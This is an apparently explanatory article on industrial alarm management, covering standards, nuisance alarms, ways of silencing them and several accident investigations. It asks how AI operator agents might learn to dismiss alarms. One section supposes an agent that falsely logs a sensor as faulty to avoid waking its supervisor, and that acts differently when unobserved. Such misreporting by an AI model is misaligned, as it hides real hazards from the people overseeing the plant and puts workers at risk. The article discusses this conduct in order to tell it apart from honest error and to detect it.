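# How Autonomous Agents Learn to Suppress Alarms, and How Alarm Rationalization Could Govern Them

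## Alarms, nuisance alarms and the ways of silencing them

Refineries, chemical works and other process plants run mostly under automatic control, while a few operators watch from a control room. When a pressure or level drifts out of its normal range, an alarm alerts an operator to deal with it. Alarm management is the engineering practice of deciding which conditions should trigger an alarm. It exists largely because plants ended up with too many alarms. Adding an alarm to an old control panel required wiring and space on the board, but on a digital control system it takes only a few keystrokes, so engineers added alarms freely. Operators who hear alarms all day that require no action may come to discount all alarms, including important ones.

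AI systems have begun to take over parts of this work. An operator-style agent is an AI system that receives alarms or alerts and decides, with some authority to act, whether to respond, escalate or dismiss them. Such an agent might also come to treat a real warning as a nuisance, and the rules that plants already apply to alarms might prevent this. The main rule is alarm rationalization, an engineering review to decide whether each alarm is justified and record its cause, consequence, response and priority. No published study appears to have followed an agent in a working plant as it learned to suppress alarms. The evidence comes from people, software operations and simulation, and applying it to plants requires inference.

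### What counts as an alarm

The International Society of Automation's technical report *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats the definition of an alarm from the society's standard, ISA-18.2. An alarm is a sound or visible signal that indicates to the operator a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Under the last four words, a signal is not an alarm if the operator can do nothing about the condition or has no need to act soon, even if the condition sounds serious.

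Honeywell's *De-mystifying Alarm Management Standards*, a 2021 paper from a maker of control systems, says that a pump failing to start should raise an alarm, because someone can still act before the consequences arrive. A pump starting on schedule should not raise one, because that message is an event and belongs in a database for later review. exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm*, from a safety consultancy, defines three other kinds of message. An alert reports an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but doesn't meet the criteria for an alarm. A prompt calls for a timely response during normal operation, such as granting an authorization, and a notice needs no timely response. Plants that show all of these on the alarm display make the alarms harder to notice. Software teams use "alert" much more loosely, for nearly any message from their monitoring tools.

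An interlock is automatic protective logic that acts on the plant independently of the operator when a limit is crossed, for example by closing a valve or stopping a compressor. The alarm normally comes first and gives the operator a chance to fix the problem before the interlock trips. Honeywell warns against relying too heavily on the later layers of protection, since safety equipment can also fail when it is needed.

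### The standards and their numbers

The vocabulary comes from three documents, and older papers often quote superseded editions. ISA-18.2 first appeared in 2009, and the current edition, which ISA still sells, dates from 2016. According to ISA, the committee planned to begin the next version in 2023, but ISA's publication news, which runs into 2026, lists no successor. The international counterpart, IEC 62682, began in 2014 as an adaptation of ISA-18.2. Its second edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), is current. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of equipment users, first published in 1999. Its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), replaced the third of 2013. ISA-18.2 divides alarm management into a lifecycle of ten stages: philosophy, identification, rationalization, detailed design, implementation, operation, maintenance,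 monitoring and assessment, management of change, and audit.

For the types of bad alarm, OPC Foundation's *Terms* reproduces the IEC 62682 definitions. (The OPC Foundation publishes OPC UA, a common interface through which plant software exchanges data.) A nuisance alarm is one that sounds excessively or unnecessarily, or that does not clear after the operator has made the correct response. Several kinds fall under it:

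- A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly within a short time. Honeywell's working figure is three times in one minute.
- A fleeting alarm comes and goes quickly, in ten seconds or less by Honeywell's figure, without necessarily repeating.
- A stale alarm stays on for an extended period, commonly 24 hours or more. Honeywell reports that EEMUA 191 also has the term standing alarm, for one that comes in and remains for up to 24 hours, and that ISA-18.2 leaves that term undefined.

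None of these definitions requires the alarm to be false. A chattering alarm may come from a pressure that is hovering at its limit. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists broken equipment and ineffective corrective action among the causes of stale alarms, so the abnormal condition may be real there too. "Nuisance" describes an alarm's effect on the operator, though it is easily misread as meaning that nothing is wrong with the plant.

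An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than one operator can handle. The IEC definition gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. Honeywell describes reporting software that starts the count at ten and ends the flood when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. One fault can start a flood because a single process event can set off several alarms at roughly the same time (Alford, 2019, *Applying Alarm Management*).

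Honeywell also gives the performance targets from ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191. The EEMUA column below comes from the 2013 edition, so a plant using those figures should check them against the 2024 edition.

| Measure, per operator | ISA-18.2 (2016) | EEMUA 191 (2013 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate per 10 minutes | About 1 very likely acceptable; about 2 the most manageable | Under 1 very likely acceptable; 2 manageable; 5 likely over-demanding; over 10 very likely unacceptable |
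| Peak in 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | After a major upset: under 10 should be manageable; 20 to 100 hard to cope with; over 100 excessive |
| Time over target | Under 1% of time in flood | Under 10% of time above the acceptable rate |
| Long-lasting alarms | Fewer than 5 stale on any day | Fewer than 10 standing, in a system with over 1,000 configured alarms |
| Silenced alarms | None suppressed outside approved methods | Fewer than 30 shelved, leaving out maintenance |

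For chattering and fleeting alarms the ISA target is simply zero, with a plan to correct any that occur.

These rates measure a human being. Software can read ten messages in well under a second, so a flood in the plant's sense need not overload an agent at all. If an agent starts to ignore alarms, sheer volume is a less obvious explanation than it is for a person, and one has to look at what the agent has learned from the alarms and from the outcomes that followed them. (The supervisor to whom it escalates still has the old limits.)

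### One high-pressure alarm from start to finish

Suppose a vessel normally runs at 8 bar. Its high-pressure alarm is set at 10 bar, and at 12 bar an interlock shuts off the feed. An outlet valve then sticks partly closed, and the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute.

The alarm becomes active when the pressure reaches 10 bar. A horn sounds and a line flashes on the operator's screen. In the IEC standard's sequence, the alarm has gone from normal to unacknowledged. The operator presses a key to acknowledge it, and the horn stops. Acknowledging the alarm means only that someone has noticed it, and the alarm stays active while the pressure continues to rise.

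Next the operator has to diagnose the cause and respond within what the standards call the allowable response time, the longest the operator can wait after the alarm sounds and still avoid the consequence. Here the pressure takes 20 minutes to climb from 10 to 12 bar. If opening a bypass takes 5 minutes to have any effect, the operator has 15 minutes to decide and act.

The operator opens the bypass and the pressure falls. The alarm clears a little below 10 bar because engineers usually set a small margin, the deadband, to keep it from flickering at the limit. The OPC Foundation specification also defines an optional step, confirming the alarm, which is separate from acknowledging it. In its example, an operator acknowledges a motor's high temperature, reduces the load, and then confirms that a corrective action has taken place. The specification also allows a system to acknowledge an alarm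 automatically once the condition has gone away, so a recorded acknowledgement does not prove that anyone looked at the alarm.

### Five ways to make it quiet

Suppose this alarm has sounded every night for a month and the operator is tired of it. The easiest remedy is shelving, in which the operator hides the alarm temporarily, normally with a time limit after which it returns. In suppression by design, an engineer writes logic that hides the alarm in a defined plant state, such as when a crew pressurizes the vessel for a test. Removal from service is usually used when a technician has to repair or recalibrate the pressure transmitter.

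Those three are suppression in the strict sense, because the operator does not get the alarm even though the alarm condition may be present. The OPC Foundation specification describes shelved, suppressed and out-of-service alarms as still fully functional, so software can keep receiving them and a later reviewer can see that the pressure passed 10 bar. An older method, disabling, stopped the alarm from being processed. ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 have dropped it, and the specification recommends against using it.

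Raising the limit from 10 bar to 11.5 also stops the nightly alarm, but it adds nothing to the list of suppressed alarms, so the alarm still looks healthy. From 11.5 bar, though, the pressure takes only 5 minutes to reach the interlock. The bypass needs those 5 minutes to work, so the operator's 15 minutes have shrunk to zero. Fitzpatrick, in *Alarm management life cycle*, gives a worse case. A monitor for hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas, alarms routinely, and someone raises its set point to get rid of the "nuisance" spike, which could be real gas escaping each time a worker takes a sample. Fitzpatrick, who was managing director of ISA's alarm committee, expected an audit to catch such a change if the site manages its gas alarms as a class. Siemens describes sites where the settings change from one operator to the next, and blames a lack of management of change, the procedure for reviewing,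 approving and recording a change before anyone makes it.

The fifth way is dismissal. The operator acknowledges the alarm, judges that it needs no response, and does nothing. The alarm system is unchanged, so the alarm will sound again when the same condition recurs.

If a system keeps audit records, OPC Foundation's *Audit Events* requires an entry whenever an alarm is shelved, removed from service or suppressed, including automatic suppression by the system. Acknowledging an alarm also requires an entry, as does silencing the horn without acknowledging the alarm. The entry for a timed shelving includes its duration. The wording in the foundation's list of terms is weaker for a changed limit, where the system "should" generate an audit event, than for the other cases, where it "shall".

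So four of the five ways should leave a record of the silencing itself, showing who did what and when, though the record may not include why. Changing the limit also leaves a gap in the alarm log, because the alarm never becomes active between 10 and 11.5 bar. A reviewer would have to check the pressure history to see what the change had hidden.

Dismissing an alarm leaves less of a record than the other ways of silencing it. The only entry is the acknowledgement, whose comment field may be blank, and an operator who went on to fix the problem would have left the same entry. On systems that use confirmation, a missing confirmation might reveal the dismissal. Yet for those fifteen minutes the vessel is no better protected than if the operator had shelved the alarm. Fitzpatrick suggests tracking how long a safety-relevant alarm spends shelved or out of service, since it offers no protection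 during that time, but this measure does not include dismissals.

### Agents in the operator's seat

The clearest examples of operator-style agents so far come from software operations. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes NeuBird, a company whose agent replaces the incident commander, the person who runs the response when a computer system fails. NeuBird's president said that some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day when they signed up, and that one had a chat channel of 900 people just to sort incidents. The agent looks for the root cause and brings in humans when it needs their judgment. This account comes from the vendor and gives no figure for how often the agent is wrong. But at millions of alerts a day, people can look at only a small fraction, so whatever selects that fraction is in effect dismissing the rest.

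A hypothetical plant version would monitor the vessel described above during the night shift. It would connect to the alarm server as client software, read the alarms and process measurements, and call the supervisor when it saw fit. The OPC Foundation defines an operator as a person, but the commands for acknowledging and shelving alarms are ordinary software calls, so an agent with the right permissions could issue them. An agent that can only acknowledge alarms can dismiss them but not suppress them. If it can also shelve alarms, it can suppress them, and if it can write to the limits, it can make an alarm disappear from the log.

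### Misjudgment, habit and concealment

The high-pressure alarm sounds at 03:10. The agent acknowledges it but does nothing else, and the interlock trips at 03:30. At least three different things could have happened.

It may have been an honest misjudgment. The agent compared the reading with a second gauge, which had frozen at 8 bar, and concluded that the first transmitter was faulty. This conclusion was wrong but followed from the evidence, and a working second gauge would have changed it.

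Or the agent had learned to dismiss the alarm. Forty alarms from this transmitter had been false, and at some point the agent stopped checking the second gauge. The habit might be in the model itself, as a result of training, or in the shift notes that the agent reads before it decides. All forty dismissals may have been correct, but the habit becomes a problem when something changes, such as a technician replacing the transmitter, and the agent keeps dismissing alarms without checking.

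In deliberate concealment, the agent reaches the correct conclusion and acts to keep other people from reaching it. For example, it works out that the pressure really is high but logs the sensor as faulty so that nobody will look, perhaps because its score drops each time it wakes the supervisor.

The audit record is identical in all three cases, apart from whatever the agent wrote in the comment field. Experiments can distinguish the cases better. If an experimenter replays the alarm with the second gauge reading 10 bar, an agent that misjudged will change its answer, while an agent acting from habit will probably dismiss the alarm again. If the alarm has an unfamiliar name, the habitual agent may start to investigate. To detect concealment, the experimenter needs to compare what the agent concluded with what it reported, and check whether its behaviour changes when it expects nobody to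 look. The cases can still be hard to separate, because an agent acting from habit can produce a plausible reason after the fact, which looks much like a cover story in the record.

The main concerns here are misjudgment and habit, because either can lead an agent with nothing to hide to silence an alarm. They need different remedies, since a better second gauge helps an agent that misjudged but not one that has stopped looking at the gauge.

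## Accidents in which operators had stopped believing an alarm

Operators were dismissing real alarms out of habit long before anyone thought of having software handle alarms. In January 2010, about 2,000 pounds of methyl chloride, a toxic and extremely flammable gas, leaked over five days inside a DuPont chemical plant in Belle, West Virginia. An alarm had gone off when the equipment failed, but the operators ignored it.

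### The burst disc at DuPont Belle

The gas escaped through a rupture disc, a safety device that bursts to keep a vessel from exploding under pressure. A burst disc leaves the vessel open. Belle had a battery-operated alarm to alert operators if this disc burst.

*U.S. Chemical Safety Board News Conference* (2011), at which federal investigators released their draft report, describes the sequence. The disc failed during maintenance and set off its alarm, but the operators did not realize that it had burst. They restarted the unit on January 17. Methyl chloride flowed through the burst disc and out of a badly placed drain hole inside the building, in an area where people seldom went. The gas is colourless, and its faint sweet smell is not a reliable warning. Staff found the leak on January 22, after an air monitor in the building raised a separate alarm.

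The disc's alarm had a history of false alarms, and the operators had come to view it as a nuisance "that could safely be ignored", as one CSB investigator put it. In alarm management, this is called a dismissal.

The operators were right that the alarm was unreliable. The CSB blamed poor design and inadequate maintenance, and found the system too unreliable to warn of a methyl chloride release. The operators' mistake was to conclude that an alarm that is usually false is safe to ignore. An unreliable alarm on a flammable gas system is a reason to repair the alarm, or to check the disc each time it goes off until it is repaired.

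The order of events probably made the mistake easier to make. If the disc burst before the restart, as the dates suggest, there may have been no methyl chloride in the vessel to escape, and ignoring the alarm would have done no harm then. Ignoring it became dangerous on January 17, when the plant's condition changed and nobody reconsidered the earlier judgment. The air monitor eventually served as a second gauge, because it measured the gas in the room independently of the disc's alarm.

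DuPont reviewed the disc alarm more than once, but no review stopped operators from habitually ignoring it. Managers had approved the alarm's design through the company's management of change reviews, which the CSB later faulted as incomplete. Safety reviews after that approval also left the nuisance alarm unresolved, which the investigators counted as a root cause of the continuing release.

In October 2011 the Board recommended that DuPont work with its operations staff to find out what was causing nuisance alarms at all its facilities. It also asked for a company-wide alarm management program, with initial and refresher training. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013), DuPont evaluated nuisance alarms at 56 American sites that handled higher-hazard chemicals and sorted the causes into five categories. The company reported completing a six-step program at 52 manufacturing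 sites by the end of 2012. It gave 290 people two days of classroom training, and 10,151 operators and line managers completed a computer course that tested their understanding. The Board closed the recommendation as acceptable in April 2013.

That is a large effort, but the CSB summary reports the number of sites and people, not how many nuisance alarms remained or whether operators had begun to respond to alarms they used to ignore.

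DuPont did not accept everything in the final report, but the objection that EHS Today's *CSB Investigation on Three Accidents at DuPont Belle WVa Plant* quotes in detail concerns a 1988 memo about a different chemical, phosgene. In the same statement, the company said it had started a new best practice for alarm management.

### The alarm system switched off at Pryor Trust

At Belle the operators distrusted one alarm. On a drilling rig in Pittsburg County, Oklahoma, two drillers turned off all of them.

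A crew drilling for gas normally keeps the well full of a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight holds the gas back in the rock. If gas enters anyway, the crew should notice signs such as a rising volume of mud in the tanks and close the blowout preventer, a stack of devices that seals the well. On January 22, 2018, both protections failed at the Pryor Trust well. The well blew out and caught fire, killing five workers in the driller's cabin.

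According to CSB's *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019), a driller could use the screen to change the alarm limits, silence a single alarm, turn off the horn, or deactivate the whole system, including the visual warnings. The night driller deactivated the whole system at 6:30 on the evening before the blowout. The day driller turned it on the next morning and then off again, so it was on for only 20 seconds of the 14 hours leading up to the blowout.

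Nobody knows why either driller did this. The CSB thinks it plausible that they found the alarms irrelevant, because the alarm limits suited drilling and the crew was by then pulling pipe out of the well and circulating mud. The investigators worked out which alarms would have sounded during those hours, and most had no bearing on the gas entering the well. Here too the drillers seem to have been mostly right about the alarms, but the switch silenced all of them, including the few that mattered.

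The CSB lists the switched-off alarm system among the factors that led both drillers to miss the gas. But it also concluded that the system would not have effectively alerted the driller to the imminent blowout even if it had been on, because the useful alarms would have arrived among so many useless ones. The crew also had trouble reading the well data because they had connected some equipment in an unusual way, and they skipped key checks for flow from the well. The case is therefore good evidence that people will turn off a badly configured alarm system, but much weaker evidence that leaving it on would have saved anyone.

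The record of the switch-off is uncertain. It comes from internal developer logs at Pason, the company that supplied the rig's data system. Pason told the CSB that it had never tried to compile such a record before and had not validated the process. If nobody had extracted this information before, a supervisor was probably not checking it during the job. Patterson-UTI, the drilling contractor, had no guidance on alarm limits for pulling pipe or circulating mud, and its management of change policy had no method for approving changes to a procedure during work.

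The alarm limits had also drifted from company policy. Patterson required the alarm for gained or lost mud to sound at a change of 5 barrels, and never more than 10, but the recovered data showed it set to sound at a gain of 15 barrels or a loss of 40.

Patterson had not carried out an alarm rationalization. The CSB argued that a rationalization could have identified which alarms mattered in each kind of operation, and that the drillers might then have left the system on. In the CSB's example, the mud-tank alarms would be turned off when those tanks are not in use, and the flow alarm could be disabled while certain pumps are running. This is suppression by design, in which some alarms are silenced after a review so that drillers are less likely to silence them all. It is a reasonable guess that the two drillers would have behaved differently, but still a guess.

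Other rigs had similar problems. A 2017 conference paper quoted by the CSB reported between 6,000 and more than 50,000 driller alarms a week on a typical modern offshore rig. That is roughly 6 to 50 every ten minutes, compared with the process industry's target of one or two. The study found no drilling contractor that had performed a rationalization.

Patterson told the Board in December 2021 that it had taken other steps instead of writing a single document on alarm philosophy and rationalization, and CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2022) accepts those steps as an alternative. The drilling contractors' trade association later led the writing of new industry guidance, which covers alarms that change with the operation. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2025) rates that work as exceeding what the Board had asked for. The measures listed in CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 22* include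 how often crews turn off the horn or the entire alarm system. Tracking this could have exposed the practice before anyone was hurt.

### Fort Totten, where software cleared the alarms

On Washington's Metrorail, the transit authority, rather than any individual operator, had decided to disregard a whole class of alarms. It made the decision in advance, and a computer carried it out.

Metrorail divides its track into blocks and detects trains electrically. A transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end of the block. If the signal arrives, a relay stays up and the system treats the block as vacant. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the relay drops and the block counts as occupied. Near Fort Totten station on June 22, 2009, faulty equipment produced a stray signal that imitated the real one. The relay stayed up while a train was standing on the block, and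 a second train ran into it. Nine people died, as NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) reports. (The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigates American transport accidents.)

Software in the control centre checked for circuits with implausible readings. It raised a "failed-occupied" alarm about 5,000 times a week, when a block appeared occupied with no train next to it. It also raised a "failed-vacant" alarm about 3,000 times a week, when a block appeared vacant but the pattern of neighbouring blocks implied a train. Many alarms came from "bobbing" circuits, which flickered between vacant and occupied when no train was present, much as a chattering alarm does in a plant.

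Because bobbing was so common, the transit authority classed both alarms as minor. A controller had to acknowledge a major alarm, and someone had to delete it by hand. If a minor alarm went unacknowledged for 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. According to the NTSB, if every sign of a train disappeared and did not return within 30 seconds, the software also removed the train's image from the display without raising any alarm. This rule was meant to clear "ghost" trains created by bobbing circuits, and the system created and deleted more than 1,000 of them a week.

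The classification was based on how often the alarms occurred. Frequent alarms are a good reason to suspect faulty equipment, but they do not show that any particular alarm is harmless. A track circuit that wrongly reads vacant is also far more dangerous than one that wrongly reads occupied, yet both alarms got the same treatment.

The larger problem seems to have been that the alarms were almost never worth acting on, rather than how many there were. Spread evenly over the week and the centre's three control consoles, 8,000 alarms come to fewer than three per console every ten minutes, well below what the process industry counts as a flood. They did not arrive evenly, however, and controllers had other alarms to deal with. About 100 of the system's roughly 3,000 track circuits produced most of the 8,000, so repairing those circuits would have removed most of the needless alarms.

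The NTSB concluded that controllers "could not have been expected to be aware of the impending collision", given the design of the information system and the high number of routine track-circuit alarms. The forum thread *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten* reproduces the Board's findings.

The deleted alarms could have been reviewed, because the system saved its alarm logs and every change in track occupancy. After the collision, engineers searched this history for circuits with odd timing and tested them, along with others in the same equipment rooms. The NTSB reports that 20 of the first 96 circuits tested had the kind of stray signal found at Fort Totten. Wider testing of 1,482 circuits found another 82, and the transit authority judged that eight of those needed correction.

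Of these accidents, Fort Totten comes closest to an AI agent's situation, because software dismissed the alarms. That software followed a fixed rule, so anyone who wanted to know why an alarm had disappeared could read the rule. An agent that had learned the same policy from experience might clear the same alarms with no written rule for anyone to question.

### The flood at Milford Haven

Real alarms can also go unanswered for reasons other than distrust. On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to the British Health and Safety Executive's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, an excessive number of alarms during the emergency made the operators' response less effective. The control screens gave no overview of the process. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as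 open, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

During an alarm flood, operators deal with the alarms they can get to and never judge the rest, so there is no decision about those alarms for anyone to review. An agent could have read every alarm at Milford Haven, but it would have received the same false reading from the valve.

The usual remedy for alarm floods is to suppress more alarms. A presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident complained, in a passage the CSB quotes, that more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, with no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. A rule against silencing alarms would therefore have made conditions in some of these control rooms worse.

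### Why accident reports cannot give the odds

Investigators start from accidents, so the ignored alarms they find are the ones that came before accidents. Measuring how dangerous it is to ignore an alarm would require counting all the ignored alarms and how many were followed by accidents. Suppose operators had ignored a real warning before each of ten accidents. If they had ignored only 20 alarms in total, the habit was reckless. If they had ignored a million, each dismissal carried a risk of one in 100,000, and whether that was acceptable would depend on how bad the accidents were and how much time and money it would have taken to check the alarms.

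The missing number can be roughly estimated for Fort Totten. Metrorail had 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or more than 400,000 a year, and almost all of them must have been harmless to ignore. In their statement on Belle, the investigators mention a history of false alarms but do not give the number, so readers cannot judge from it how reasonable the operators' distrust was. Laboratory experiments can provide such counts because the experimenter knows which alarms were real and records every response.

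Hindsight also helped the CSB sort the Pryor Trust alarms into relevant and irrelevant, because it knew that gas had been entering the well. The drillers would have had to sort them without that knowledge. Their motives are even harder to establish. The CSB wrote in its report's summary that excessive alarms "likely" led the drillers to turn the system off, but in its detailed analysis it called their reasons unknown.

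Which cases become public also depends on chance. The methyl chloride leak at Belle caused no reported acute injuries, but it was the first of three accidents at the plant within 33 hours, and the last, a phosgene release, killed a worker. Without that death, the ignored disc alarm might never have become public. Other plants may have had the same kind of leak and found it in time, and an operator elsewhere may have checked a notorious nuisance alarm, found a burst disc and replaced it before start-up. Neither event would normally produce an accident report.

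## What plant alarm records show about floods, chattering and filtering

A plant's control system records every alarm, so its log, unlike accident reports, includes alarms that operators ignored without harm. Researchers have used these logs to count alarms, find the ones that repeat pointlessly and work out how many a filter would remove. The logs are much less useful for deciding whether a particular ignored alarm was real.

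### A few alarms make most of the noise

*An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) collected the surveys then available. One covered 15 plants, including refineries, pharmaceutical plants and power stations. In normal operation they averaged between 2 and 33 alarms every ten minutes, and during upsets they peaked at between 72 and 625. In another survey, 15 of 29 Japanese chemical plants exceeded EEMUA's benchmark for the average rate per operator, and the worst averaged 7.5 alarms every ten minutes. Most of the surveys did not divide alarm rates by the number of operators, so comparing their figures with per-operator targets can make the plants look worse than they were.

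Wang and colleagues also examined a 300-megawatt generating unit in Shandong, China, with alarms on 1,942 of its 24,079 measured variables. Over 31 days in March 2014, the unit averaged 119 alarms every ten minutes, or more than half a million in the month. The ten-minute counts ranged from 19 to 342, so a single operator would have been in a flood for the entire month.

Newer records can look just as bad. *From Logs to Insights in the Pulp & Paper Industry* (Santoso, Wijaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could answer operators' questions about alarms, using 15 half-hour log files from a paper mill. The files held 16,843 alarms, or about 374 every ten minutes. But the researchers chose these files partly for their high event frequency and do not say how many operators shared the load, so the figure is a poor estimate of the rate one operator normally faces.

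Much of this volume is chatter. Wang and colleagues quote one estimate that chattering alarms account for 10% to 60% of all alarm occurrences, and an analysis of 75 alarm systems in which the average was over 70%. The figures may differ because engineers define chattering differently. A handful of alarms can dominate a log. The control-system maker Emerson suggests that a plant's ten most frequent alarms should contribute no more than about 5% of the total, and that the plant should act if they exceed 20%. Guy (2016) analysed 92 days of plant alarms in an engineering dissertation, *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, and found that the most frequent alarms distorted the other performance measures. Guy estimated that targeted suppression could cut the alarm rate by 30%.

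Some nuisance alarms don't chatter. In the Shandong unit, an alarm sounded whenever a control loop went from automatic to manual, even though operators often made the switch themselves. A feedwater pump raised a high-flow alarm when the plant needed more water, and later a low-flow alarm because it had been shut down. The pump was working properly both times, but recognizing that requires knowing what it was supposed to be doing. A timing filter wouldn't reliably remove such alarms, because the reading really is past its limit and may stay there.

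### Measuring chatter

The usual rule of thumb for chattering, three alarms in a minute, identifies the worst cases but does not rank them. Kondaveeti and colleagues developed a measure that needs only the alarm log, described in Kondaveeti's University of Alberta doctoral thesis, *Advanced Analysis and Redesign of Industrial Alarm Systems*. It starts from the run length, the number of seconds between consecutive soundings of the same alarm. Counting how often each run length occurs gives the run-length distribution. Most run lengths for a chattering alarm are a few seconds, while those for an ordinary alarm are much longer and more widely spread.

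The chattering index, written ψ, turns the distribution into one number:

ψ = sum over all run lengths r of P(r) × 1/r

P(r) is the share of gaps that lasted r seconds. Dividing by r gives short gaps the most weight. Suppose an alarm sounds at 0, 2, 4 and 14 seconds. Its gaps are 2, 2 and 10 seconds, so ψ is 2/3 × 1/2 plus 1/3 × 1/10, or about 0.37. An alarm that sounded every second would score 1, the maximum. Kondaveeti put the cut-off for the worst chattering at 0.05, which corresponds to three alarms a minute.

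The index can rank alarms differently from a simple count. In a week of data from a plant that extracts oil from sand, one alarm sounded 91 times and another 190 times, but the first had the higher index because it sounded in tight bursts.

The index also misses a kind of nuisance that matters a good deal for trust, because it measures only chattering, not whether anyone still responds to an alarm. The high-pressure alarm that sounds every night for a month has gaps of 86,400 seconds and an index of about 0.00001, yet the operator may have stopped believing it weeks ago.

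For alarms that do chatter, simple fixes work remarkably well. Kondaveeti reports two alarms with more than a month of data before and after a redesign:

| Alarm | Change | Count before | Count after | ψ before | ψ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Average the last five readings | 218 | 26 | 0.1322 | 0.0009 |
| Density | Widen the deadband from 1% to 5% | 1,248 | 44 | 0.0848 | 0.0021 |

At the oil sands plant, four months of weekly reviews using related tools (filtering, deadbands, delays and the removal of duplicates) cut the weekly alarm count by over 90%. But the thesis notes that the two redesigns did not consider how much later the new settings would detect a real problem, so the table shows only the benefit. In *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*, Abonyi, Dorgo and colleagues raise a similar objection to counting alarms, and instead judge them by how informative and actionable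 they are.

### Finding floods and comparing them

Chatter also distorts the statistics on floods. In *Similarity Analysis of Industrial Alarm Flood Data*, Ahmed (2011) identified floods by counting, for every second of the log, the alarms in the previous ten minutes. A count above ten marked a flood. Ahmed then extended the flood back to when the count began rising from zero and forward to when it returned to zero. The extension back was meant to capture the first few alarms, which may help identify the cause.

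To see how much chatter contributed to floods, Ahmed merged repeats of the same alarm that came close together, then counted the floods again. Over six months of plant data, floods fell from 66 to 33, and the alarms inside them fell from about 6,500 to about 1,380, based on the monthly averages in the thesis. Half of the floods existed only because a few alarms kept repeating. The floods that remained in the last two months still averaged more than 80 alarms each.

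Wang and colleagues trace one flood at the Shandong unit, on January 24, 2014, to a disturbance that spread through connected equipment. In 13 minutes, 80 different alarms sounded. The flood started with high steam pressure. The operators adjusted the coal feed in the wrong direction, realized their mistake and shut down two coal mills. The pressure then dropped sharply, the water level in the boiler drum rose too far, and the unit tripped. Several of the 80 alarms came from the operators' own corrections, such as switching control loops to manual. The operators made their mistake in responding to the first alarm, so hiding the later ones might not have prevented the trip.

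At Milford Haven, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or about one every five seconds for each operator. Nobody can diagnose a plant at that speed, so researchers have tried to recognise alarm floods by their pattern. If a new flood resembles an earlier one whose cause is known, the operator has a likely cause to check first.

Ahmed compared 39 flood sequences using three measures of distance. The first used how often each alarm directly followed another, and the second used the relative occurrence of alarms. The third, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses two sequences to align them as closely as possible, so a slow flood can match a fast one with the same order of alarms.

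This approach has two weaknesses. A library of past floods has no match for a new kind of fault. And the first alarm in a flood does not always point to the cause, as Wang and colleagues warn, because the order of alarms depends on where engineers set each limit and how quickly each measurement changes. AI agents face the same problem. In *OperAItor* (2026), a simulated chemical plant with 22 alarms, one equipment fault can set off several at once, and an agent that treats each alarm as a separate problem may intervene in the wrong place.

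### Deadband and on-delay step by step

The vessel from the earlier example has a high-pressure alarm at 10 bar. If its pressure hovers near that limit, seven successive readings might be 9.9, 10.1, 9.8, 10.2, 9.7, 10.1 and 9.5 bar. With no filter, the alarm sounds three times, once for each reading above 10 bar, and clears at the next reading each time.

A deadband prevents this by requiring the pressure to fall a small margin below the limit before the alarm clears. According to Kondaveeti, the standards suggest starting with a deadband of 2% of the operating range for pressure. If the range is 0 to 20 bar, the deadband is 0.4 bar and the alarm clears only below 9.6. It now sounds at the first 10.1, stays on through 9.8 and 9.7, and clears at 9.5, so there is one alarm instead of three. The deadband does not delay the first alarm. Its drawback is that the alarm may stay on after the pressure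 has returned to normal, and a second excursion during that time raises no new alarm.

An on-delay makes the alarm wait until the reading has been over the limit for a set time or a set number of samples in a row. With an on-delay of three samples, the same seven readings produce no alarm, because no three in a row are above 10. This spares the operator a distraction if the readings were noise, but delays the warning if they were the start of a leak or a blockage.

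A third option is an off-delay, which keeps the alarm on for a while after the reading returns to normal, so that if the reading soon becomes abnormal again, it does not count as a new alarm. In one industrial case, Kondaveeti calculated that a five-second off-delay would remove 70% of the occurrences without delaying the first alarm.

Plants routinely combine these tools. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a plant that handles liquid argon for a physics experiment and uses deadbands, delays and shelving on its alarms. The plant also holds automatic text messages about non-critical alarms until business hours, which can delay them all night.

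### What an on-delay costs

Adnan and Chen define a false alarm as one raised when nothing is abnormal, and a missed alarm as one not raised when a fault is present. Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but makes missed ones more likely. An on-delay involves a similar trade-off, whose size can be calculated with basic algebra under a simple assumption.

Let p be the chance that a reading exceeds the limit when the plant is normal, and q the chance during a fault. With an on-delay of n samples, the alarm is active only if the last n readings all exceeded the limit. If the readings are independent, the chance of this is pⁿ in normal operation and qⁿ during a fault, so the alarm is silent on a share 1 − qⁿ of the samples taken during a fault.

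The mean wait takes one more step. Let E(k) be the average number of samples needed to see k high readings in a row. To get there, the plant must first produce k − 1 in a row, which takes E(k − 1) samples, and then one more reading. With probability q that reading is high and the run is complete. With probability 1 − q it is low and the count starts again from zero. So

E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − q) × E(k)

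which rearranges to E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1) / q. Starting from E(0) = 0 and adding up the terms gives

mean wait = (1 − qⁿ) / ((1 − q) × qⁿ) samples

This example uses p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, with one reading a second. These values describe a noisy measurement whose faults are still fairly obvious. The last column counts separate false alarms rather than samples. A new false alarm starts when a low reading is followed by n high ones, which has probability (1 − p) × pⁿ.

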